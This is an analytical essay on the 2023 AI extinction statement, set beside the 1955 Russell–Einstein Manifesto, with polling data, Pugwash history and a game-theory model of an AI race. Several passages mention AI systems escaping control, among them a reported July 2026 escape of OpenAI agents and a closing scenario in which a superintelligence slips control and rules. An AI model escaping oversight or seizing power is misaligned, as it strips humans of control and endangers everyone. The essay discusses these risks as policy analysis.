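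The 2023 statement is easy to misread because it puts extinction, an outcome, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, events that can turn out in many ways. COVID-19, for example, killed well under 1% of humanity. To compare like with like, a reader has to assume either that the signatories mean pandemics and nuclear wars bad enough to kill everyone, or that "extinction" is a strong word for an AI disaster that most people would survive. The broad term "societal-scale risks" makes the second reading easier.

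The literal reading fits the words better than Schneier's, which requires skipping a word. "The risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that such a risk exists, just as "the cause of the fire" presupposes that there was a fire. But the literal reading doesn't convey much either, because it doesn't include a probability.

The difference matters to a government that wants to act on the statement. It can make some mistakes in preparing for a pandemic, because the survivors can learn from them and prepare better for the next one, but if everyone might die, it has to succeed the first time.

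Headlines reported the risk of extinction but not the 2023 statement's call to make reducing it a global priority. Schneier quotes the *New York Times*, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the BBC, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Both presented as news a risk that the signatories had taken for granted. Someone who saw only the headlines learned that experts feared extinction, but not what they wanted anyone to do. The headlines still served the Center for AI Safety's aim of making the concern common knowledge.

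Nuclear war is also a confusing comparison, because it might not cause extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century at 1 in 1,000. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time is, say, 5%, his figure implies that humanity would eventually recover from about 98% of such wars. A reader who pictures nuclear war as Russell did has reason to take the sentence literally, while one who agrees with Ord has some reason to read it as Schneier did.

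Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, took the 2023 statement literally. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter he published about a week later, he wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He did see risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. The statement didn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so he planned to ask people who believed in the danger.

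### Important or urgent

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, agreed that extinction from AI would be bad but weren't convinced that preventing it was a global priority. They thought global priorities should be the most important and most urgent problems humanity faces. In spring 2023, they believed that the COVID-19 pandemic was still under way, that Russia's war in Ukraine made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely already begun. They asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as these.

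Lazar and colleagues then argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who had signed should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. But they thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was "a way off yet" and needed a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. In that case, they argued, AI's present harms deserved more weight. They also saw no reason to trust people to handle future AI if those people wouldn't do the hard work on the harms already here.

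A problem's urgency depends on how soon people have to start working on it, which may be long before it does any harm. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in 30 years and a mission to deflect it takes 25 years to prepare, the work has to start within five years. Learning to control a very capable AI might also take a long time, and nobody could correct a mistake after an extinction.

The dilemma also leaves out competition. A company head who thinks the danger is near might expect that closing his own laboratory would only let a less careful rival take the lead, so he might want a rule that binds everyone. That belief is coherent, though convenient for someone who wants to keep building. Some of the researchers had already gone further than the statement. Bengio, for example, had signed the March letter calling for a pause.

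Much of this dispute is about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about values. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI forever, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

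If the same is true of Lazar and colleagues, new evidence should be able to change their minds. Their forecast looks weaker than it did in 2023, given Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade and the reported escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Someone who accepts both their tests for a priority could now reasonably conclude that extinction from AI passes them.

Their point about misuse has held up better. They thought "from AI" implied an autonomous rogue agent, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much earlier. The wording doesn't exclude such people, and a malicious user was the first of Bengio's four routes to extinction. But many readers evidently distinguish between misuse and autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity,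 while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

Lazar and colleagues also noted that the statement didn't mention climate change. People tend to look for what is missing from any short list of priorities, even one that only gives examples. Including climate change might have lost the statement some support on the American right. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 Americans, 56% of Democrats but 12% of Republicans named climate change as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. The figures for nuclear war were 56% and 55%.

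### Agreement with the sentence

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, showed the exact sentence to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement's release. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

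Agreeing didn't require a high estimate of the danger. On average, the same respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Most people (68%) also worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

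Other pollsters have since used the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects two earlier results and adds its own from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026.

| When | Who answered | Agreed with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | about 40% |
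| March 2026, before the talk | 89 people in the audience | 93% |
| March 2026, after the talk | The same 89 people | 96% |

The 2026 figures come from people who chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were probably worried already, so the figures don't show that the public has changed its mind. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if outsiders left the companies largely alone, rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% afterwards. Nearly everybody had agreed with the sentence beforehand, so agreement could hardly rise.

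For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and classified the comments of the 31% who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of those comments, was that other priorities mattered more, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 22% said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Some comments counted under more than one theme. One respondent concluded that "we're not close to this" because Siri couldn't reliably take down their text messages.

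Many of those who cited other priorities were objecting to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one of them wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take "alongside" to mean that AI is just as important as the other dangers, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it is part of a general portfolio of risks. Someone who rejects the first reading may still want governments to act on AI, so the comparison may have reduced agreement with the statement. A pollster could test this by giving half the respondents a version that stops after "global priority".

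Younger people seem especially likely to object to the ranking. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger respondents mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older ones. This doesn't seem to be because they dismiss the danger. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 21% of adults under 30 named AI as a likely cause of extinction, more than in any other age group, but 49% named climate change. That may help explain why so few Harvard undergraduates agreed with a sentence that leaves climate change out.

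### When people have to choose

A respondent can agree that any number of things should be a priority. She has to leave something out only when she must choose a few or rank them. Coleman and colleagues found, for example, that most Americans called extinction in general the very highest priority in one survey, but that it came sixth of eight issues in another.

YouGov asked respondents to pick up to three dangers from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without giving them a list. It compared their answers with those from an earlier YouGov poll in Britain that did use a list.

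| Danger | Britain 2023, from a list | Britain 2024, in their own words | United States 2025, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% | 34% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% | 26% |
| Asteroids or other cosmic events | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| AI | 17% | 9% | 16% |

AI came well behind both dangers that the 2023 statement compares it with. On the American list from 2025, it finished only slightly ahead of a religious apocalypse, at 12%, and the bees dying out, at 11%. These polls measure what people think could kill everyone, not what they want governments to work on. But they suggest that many people think of nuclear war as an extinction-level threat, which makes the literal reading of the 2023 statement the natural one for them.

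In Britain, the share naming AI was about half as large when people had to think of it themselves rather than choose from a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The second explanation would mean that the public has a taboo like the one Krueger described among researchers, and that seeing AI on a pollster's list makes it an acceptable answer.

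According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A partisan divide over the danger would be a setback for a statement meant to unite people.

Still, concern rarely turns into a top priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

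About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two issues. Among voters who expected extinction, roughly 7% ranked AI that highly, compared with 6% of all voters. Allowing for rounding, a belief that AI will probably kill everyone made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked it as a top issue. Most voters who ranked it highly didn't expect extinction and were presumably thinking of jobs or something else.

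Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. Some voters may also have meant extinction in the distant future. Either way, "don't care" in his title goes too far, because people care about plenty of things that aren't among their top two political issues. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

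People accepted that those standards would have a cost. A government may therefore be able to do a lot about a danger that few voters rank first, as long as the measures don't take anything away from health care or efforts to address the cost of living. This is good news for the 2023 signatories, who didn't ask for AI to come first.

Experts' rankings also depend on the question they are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 international experts on 24 risks from AI. When they picked the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in areas they knew, but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Even a government that asks experts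 to rank risks will therefore have to decide how it wants them ranked.

### Whether one danger crowds out another

Some critics thought the statement would do harm by drawing attention away from AI's present effects. Ng quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called talk of AI doom "a huge distraction" from harms including discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

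A psychological theory called the finite pool of worry suggests how this could happen. In this theory, people can only worry so much, so a new and pressing concern displaces older or more distant ones. Researchers have mostly tested it on concern about climate change, which fell in Britain and the United States after the 2008 recession.

The pandemic was a much harder test of the "finite pool of worry" theory, and the results went against it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a lockdown. Their view of how serious climate change was did not shift significantly on three of four measures, and it fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale on the fourth. In June 2020, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future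 and 33% chose COVID-19.

War doesn't seem to drive out concern about the climate either. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analyzed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. Perhaps one disaster makes others easier to imagine. But this was a single survey, so anxious people may also just give high answers to both questions.

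Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble the *New York Times*.

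Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
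|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
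| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential risk drew concern away from present harms, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment did, and the drop just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't repeat this result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range for the true effect from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely, but a small drop remains plausible.

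People in the control group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The headlines therefore somewhat increased concern about existential harm, which was the smaller concern, and left concern about immediate harm about the same.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it has limits. Participants read five headlines once, while newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate every one highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two experiments, but based their conclusion on the separate ratings.

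Critics like Ng were also worried about regulators, whom the experiments didn't study. He argued that trying to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own takes time away from privacy, transparency or antitrust rules that would be less convenient for technology companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show how funding, expertise and agenda-setting are affected. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

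Attention may well be more limited than worry. Evensen and colleagues also found that, in about 124 million British tweets, the share mentioning "climate" fell by more than half after the pandemic began, from 0.145% to 0.064%, even though people's beliefs about climate change hardly changed. A legislature's timetable is probably more like Twitter than like a survey, because it has a fixed number of hours and a hearing on extinction uses some of them.

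*Attention on existential risk from AI* points out that those hours could come from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from AI's present harms, and that concern about one danger of a technology may draw attention to its other dangers. One could compare the number of hearings, grants and new rules on each subject before and after May 2023, but it would be difficult to separate the statement's influence from ChatGPT's. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT set off both the rush of investment and much of the talk about extinction.

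## Who is asked to act

The 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto asks three groups to act: readers to change how they think, scientists to hold a conference, and governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. The 2023 AI extinction statement does not ask any particular person or group to act.

### The jobs in the Manifesto

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto asks ordinary readers to set aside some of their strongest political feelings, which is harder than what it asks of governments. It urges governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to look for peaceful ways to settle their disputes, which most would have said they were already doing.

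Russell and Einstein also wrote that abolishing war "will demand" limits on national sovereignty, which only governments can accept. Joliot-Curie added in a footnote that everyone must agree to these limits. But the resolution leaves them out, so it never asks any government to accept them. Like the 2023 statement, the 1955 text in this passage does not name who should act, even though these limits are the greatest sacrifice it calls for.

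Russell also made a smaller, more concrete request when he launched the Manifesto. In a letter to heads of state, he asked each of them to "give public expression to your opinion" on the problem (Russell, 1955, *A statement on nuclear weapons*). A private opinion would have changed little, because leaders on both sides might already have dreaded a war, but neither side could rely on a dread that the other never admitted.

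### The duellists and their friends

Russell had explained in "Man's Peril" why leaders would not admit this unprompted. If either side announced that it would never go to war, he said, it would be "diplomatically at the mercy of the other side", so each had to keep insisting that there were provocations it would not endure.

Russell compared the two sides to duellists in former times. Often both men feared death and wanted to settle, but whoever said so first would look like a coward. Their only hope was for friends of both to suggest a settlement that the two could accept "at the same moment".

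Russell wanted neutral countries to be these friends. They could talk about how disastrous a war would be without being accused of appeasement, which since the 1930s had suggested cowardly concessions to dictators. They also had a selfish reason to step in, because fallout would probably kill their people too. Russell said that if he ran a neutral government, he would consider it his paramount duty to see that his country "would continue to have inhabitants". In a draft of this passage, he had named India.

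Russell wanted one or more neutral powers to appoint a commission of neutral experts to report on what a war with hydrogen bombs would do to the countries fighting it and to everyone else. The neutral powers would then present the report to all the great powers and invite each to say whether it agreed with the findings. Russell thought this might lead all of them to agree that a world war could no longer serve any of them.

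The invitation seems more important than the findings. Rival governments that already fear nuclear war don't learn much from a report on its effects. But if a third party asks both the same question, each can answer honestly without having raised the subject. A government that accepted the report would only be agreeing with some experts, and its enemy would be doing the same.

The analogy holds only up to that point. Unlike duellists, who can go home once they settle, governments would have to keep their agreement for as long as anyone could build a bomb. A report on the effects of war would also have left the argument for deterrence unanswered.

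### How scientists replaced the neutrals

Russell worked on the commission and the scientists' declaration at the same time, and at first he seems to have expected more from the commission. According to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, he met India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in London in early February 1955 while trying to persuade the Indian government to sponsor the report. He told Einstein that the declaration merely "runs parallel" with whatever India did. The declaration would also rely on neutrals, because Russell wanted the scientists to suggest that uncommitted governments approach both sides and get them to agree simultaneously that war could not serve either.

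Nehru apparently disliked being labeled. *Record Detail for 69999* (2014), BRACERS's catalogue entry for a letter of 22 February 1955, notes that Russell agreed to drop the word "neutral" to please him. The Indian government still backed away from the project in late March. Russell had removed the commission from his draft, as Joliot-Curie wanted, by the time he sent it to Einstein on 5 April.

Russell had not given up on the neutrals, though. On 16 April he told 150 members of 30 parliaments, meeting in Rome, that there were two ways to make statesmen realize that war was out of the question. The Press' *Bertrand Russell On World Peace* (1955) lists them as a joint proclamation by the world's most eminent scientists and an expert report by an uncommitted government. Russell also complained that the American secretary of state and the Chinese premier were "too busy" to learn that war had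 become useless. It was not worth destroying the human race, he said, "for Formosa and two tiny islands". (Formosa is now usually called Taiwan.)

Replacing a neutral government with a group of scientists changed the plan considerably, though McMaster University describes the scientists' declaration as a "slightly different plan". A neutral government could use its ambassadors to hand the same report to Washington and Moscow, then wait for both replies and announce them together. Russell could only post letters, and although sending every head of state the same text and request preserved part of the original plan, no third party would collect the answers.

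None of the eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto lived in a neutral country, so although they shared a profession, each had closer ties to one side of the Cold War than to the other. This had an advantage, because a government may listen more readily to scientists from its own side than to outsiders, and governments on both sides needed physicists.

### Who acted at Pugwash

India declined to sponsor the report but offered to host the scientists. Rotblat recalls that the organizers had already sent invitations to a conference in New Delhi in December 1956 when Russell cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railroad magnate. Within days of the Manifesto's launch, Eaton had offered to pay anonymously for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born.

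After the first Pugwash conference in July 1957, the organizers had to decide whom to address. Joseph Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered three kinds of meeting. The largest would issue resolutions to the world, a smaller kind would let scientists clarify their own thinking, and the smallest would try to influence governments. Only a few of the American and British scientists they polled wanted the large meetings, and the rest split about evenly between the other two kinds.

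The committee, chaired by Russell, chose to hold both of the smaller kinds of meeting and to address the public only rarely. In September 1958, for example, nearly 10,000 people gathered in Vienna to hear ten scientists speak.

The Pugwash meetings were otherwise private, and participants represented only themselves. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how the leaders chose whom to invite, often on personal recommendation, and hoped to pass ideas discreetly to governments through political contacts. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. Ordinary readers who had set aside their feelings about communism, as the Manifesto asked, had no part in these meetings. Russell gave more and more of his time to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a public protest movement, and played only a small role in Pugwash's later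 growth.

The quiet approach seems to have worked fairly well. McMaster University, which holds Russell's archives, credits Pugwash with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That assessment is generous, and many other people wanted the treaty too, but a story Rotblat tells suggests how Pugwash meetings could help.

In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world disarmament congress in Moscow and wanted Pugwash to send delegates. Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, formally put the request to the committee. Rotblat argued that joining an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterward Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. Topchiev was in much the same position as Russell's duellists, since he couldn't easily reject his own government's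 request but was glad when somebody else did.

### Eaton and the people left out

Eaton wanted a much wider group to act. Zaidi points out in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that Eaton began inviting intellectuals to Pugwash before the scientists came, and that he considered their 1957 conference one of a series. Guests at his first gathering, in August 1955, discussed subjects from nuclear energy to Byzantine architecture. A year later he brought together people from nine countries, including China, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Israel, to discuss the Middle East.

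Eaton believed that scientists were only part of the solution. In July 1957 he sponsored a resolution at an international humanist congress that called for "a broader conference" of political, social, philosophical and scientific experts. When humanists and a British peace group proposed a joint program, the leaders of Pugwash offered only to exchange a few delegates.

Rabinowitch later defended this policy, saying that the organization's power came from the "consonance" among the world's scientists. Rotblat gave similar reasons for the broad agreement at the first conference. He wrote that scientists learn to appraise a problem with respect for the facts, and that those at the conference knew each other's work and trusted each other's integrity. About 70% of the participants were physicists.

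These are good reasons for letting scientists assess fallout, but weaker ones for leaving disarmament to them. By Rotblat's own account, political questions took up most of Pugwash's time. The organizers also didn't apply their rule strictly. The 22 official participants in 1957 included David Cavers, a Harvard legal scholar, but not the physicist Eric Burhop, who attended and whose left-wing politics might have embarrassed the others. When the committee discussed Eaton in 1960, Skobeltzyn remarked that its claim to hold conferences of scientists was "not strictly true in all cases".

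The Manifesto could be cited both for including non-scientists and for leaving them out. It says its signatories speak as human beings, which describes historians as well as physicists, but its first sentence calls only on scientists to confer.

The dispute is weak evidence of whether non-scientists would have helped, because Eaton's politics caused most of the friction. In 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television. In September 1959 he urged the committee to endorse Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch answered that Pugwash needed "self-restraint in public statements" to bring all scientists together. The Ford Foundation had also declined to fund Pugwash, partly because it seemed too political.

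In May 1960 Russell's wife, Edith, complained that the proceedings of a recent conference described Eaton as the movement's founder. The committee resolved to correct this impression by "writing a true history of Pugwash", and Rotblat published one in 1962. Before then, the American members announced in several newspapers and journals that scientists had planned and directed the conferences and that Eaton would now attend only as a guest. Eaton's strong opinions and his money may have made his position more difficult.

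### Whose job it was in 2023

The 2023 statement doesn't say who should act or what they should do, which made it easier to gather signatures. But in the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks said that "the AI industry and governments around the world" needed to confront the risk seriously, though nobody could check whether either had done so. He also said that it was not too early to "put guardrails in place and set up institutions", but did not say who should do this.

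The 2023 statement doesn't name who should act, and this matters more than it would have in 1955. None of the Manifesto's signatories controlled any hydrogen bombs, so they could only ask others to act. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement, ran companies that were building the technology it warned about. Its wording lets a company head sign it and expect others to reduce the risk. Opening with "We will" would have made it a promise, while "Governments should" would have made it a request for regulation.

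A cynic would say this is why they signed. But a company head could also sincerely fear AI, sign the statement, and keep building it because of what his rivals are doing.

### A race between two developers

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the hope of reaching superintelligence first could set off a security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The two usual dangers of an arms race are that a rival wins and that the race triggers a war. Rendall and colleagues add a third, that everyone loses control of AI.

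A simple model shows how the third danger changes the incentives. Two developers each choose to race or to hold back. A developer that races alone gains 10, and one that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. If both hold back, they share the benefits and also get 5 each. But if either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which neither wins and each developer loses 90.

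| What the two developers do | Expected result for the first | If p is 2% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first races | 10(1 − p) − 90p | 8 | 0 |
| Only its rival races | −90p | −1.8 | −9 |
| Both race | 5(1 − p) − 90p | 3.1 | −4.5 |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when 10(1 − p) − 90p is more than 5, so p has to be below 5%. If the rival races, racing is better for any p below 100%, because the developer faces the same chance of catastrophe either way and racing gives it a chance of winning.

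When p is below 5%, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Above 5%, joint restraint is stable because a developer that broke it would only hurt itself. A race is also stable, because a developer that dropped out alone would do even worse. Understanding the danger therefore makes joint restraint stable but does not by itself bring it about.

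It does help, though, because developers who see a greater danger need less trust in their rivals. When p is above 5%, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is more than (1 − p)/19p. This threshold is 82% when p is 6%, 47% when p is 10% and 21% when p is 20%.

Developers may also disagree about p. Suppose one thinks it is 1% and races regardless. Its rival thinks p is 20%, but calculates an expected value of −14 if it races and −18 if it holds back. So it races too, even though it believes there is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. This is why Russell insisted that both sides had to understand the danger.

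The model's most doubtful assumption is that the second racer adds no risk. Rendall and colleagues think that racing pushes developers to keep lowering their safety standards, which would make two racers more dangerous than one. Suppose a lone racer creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a second racer would raise that to more than about 15%, a developer does better to hold back even when its rival races. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both unilaterally and with others, and unilateral restraint makes much more sense if careless competition causes much of the danger.

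### What the race means for the two warnings

Russell's duellists are in the bottom row of the table, with a high p. Each knows the fight may kill him, but neither can stop alone. Russell's argument that a ban on the bomb would collapse in wartime has the same structure.

The neutral commission would have addressed this directly by giving each side reason to expect the other's restraint at the same moment. The Manifesto's signatories mostly tried to convince people that p was high, and left the rest to governments. The Pugwash scientists worked more on trust. In their 1958 Vienna declaration, they wrote that arms reduction could come only after a "climate of mutual trust", which did not yet exist.

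The 2023 statement gave AI developers some information about their rivals. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis could each see that the other two had publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction. But they couldn't see each other's estimates of that risk, and in this model a developer who puts it at 1% should behave very differently from one who puts it at 10%. The signatories also didn't say what they would do if the others held back. Adding a sentence such as "We will slow down if the others do" would have given their rivals much more information, though far fewer people would probably have signed.

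### Why great powers don't step in

A government can solve the problem for developers in its own country by making them all hold back, but it can't do this for developers in a rival country. Governments therefore face the same problem with each other.

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to treat threats to humanity as security matters. Scholars say that leaders "securitize" an issue when they present it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritization means doing this on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity. Sears argued that it depends on agreement among the great powers, and that rivalry makes agreement harder because each power puts its own security first. One of his cases is the failed attempt after 1945 to put atomic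 energy under international control.

On this view, great powers may take a dangerous technology very seriously and still make things worse, because they see their rivals as the threat. Rendall and colleagues give the example of a US congressional commission that treated AI as a security matter but responded by proposing a race. In 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

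Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who race because they assume China is racing may start the contest they fear. In the model, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to race will race, which gives the rival a good reason to race as well.

Sears's argument suggests that a warning addressed to "the world" will reach governments that mostly think about each other. But the argument is only about what rivalry makes likely, and the great powers have sometimes cooperated on nuclear weapons, as in the 1963 test ban.

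### Whom later warnings call on

Since 2023, warnings about AI have usually been more specific about who should act. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is a partial exception. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, presumably to be imposed by governments, but doesn't specify which ones. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely. This would give scientists and the public something like a veto over lifting it, whereas in 1955 they had to press governments to act.

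Krueger, who first proposed the 2023 statement, has since said much more bluntly who should act. He told Canadian members of parliament that slowing or pausing AI development internationally should be "the number one foreign policy priority of every nation, including Canada". The 2023 statement had called for the risk to be one global priority among others, but Krueger now wanted it to come first, and he was speaking to people who could press a particular government to act.

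Canada's position is a little like that of Russell's neutrals because, although it isn't neutral, it isn't one of the two main rivals. Its people would die in an extinction that other countries caused, and it could propose a settlement without first giving up the lead.

Krueger also answered the argument that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will. He said one simple way to stop everyone would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which is possible because so few places help produce them. In the model, this would remove the option of racing, so the developers would no longer need to trust each other. But the governments that control the chips and factories would have to agree, and some of them are among those with the most to gain from racing.

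In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked a single government, the United States, to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Appealing to a government is a sensible choice for these employees. An engineer who stops working on a model will probably just be replaced, while a government can restrain her employer and its domestic competitors together, and can negotiate with other governments about foreign ones.

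Amodei also looked to government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause. The 2023 statement, which he signed, had left open who should act. He now proposed a law that would require his own company and its competitors to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Under the model, one would expect this from a developer that fears the technology but doesn't want to hold back alone.

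The same month, four nonprofits sued five technology companies, quoting the leaders' own warnings against them. They turned to a court, which can give orders without waiting for a new law or for the companies to agree. If the nonprofits win, the court could restrain all five companies at the same time, as Russell hoped neutral countries would do for East and West, but a laboratory in China could continue its work.

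## Whether common humanity can be invoked about AI

Russell could appeal to the whole species because he thought that no side could win a nuclear war, that nobody could want humanity to disappear, and that the danger came from human quarrels, which people could set aside. People who warn about AI often make a similar appeal, but none of these premises applies to AI unchanged.

### Whether anybody can win

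Many powerful people think somebody can win at AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some writers go further and argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

A government or company could reasonably believe that it would gain from a lead in AI. A hydrogen bomb is useful as a threat, but a government that drops one on an equally armed enemy gains nothing. A lead in AI brings benefits at every stage, in sales, scientific discoveries and better weapons. Each new model can leave its owner better off until somebody builds one that its owner can't control, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be.

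Rendall and colleagues think the country that wins a race to superintelligence could still lose, because superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. No state now rules the others, but a country with a decisive lead could. If its AI escaped control, however, the AI might rule instead, and the winning country would be no better off than the losers.

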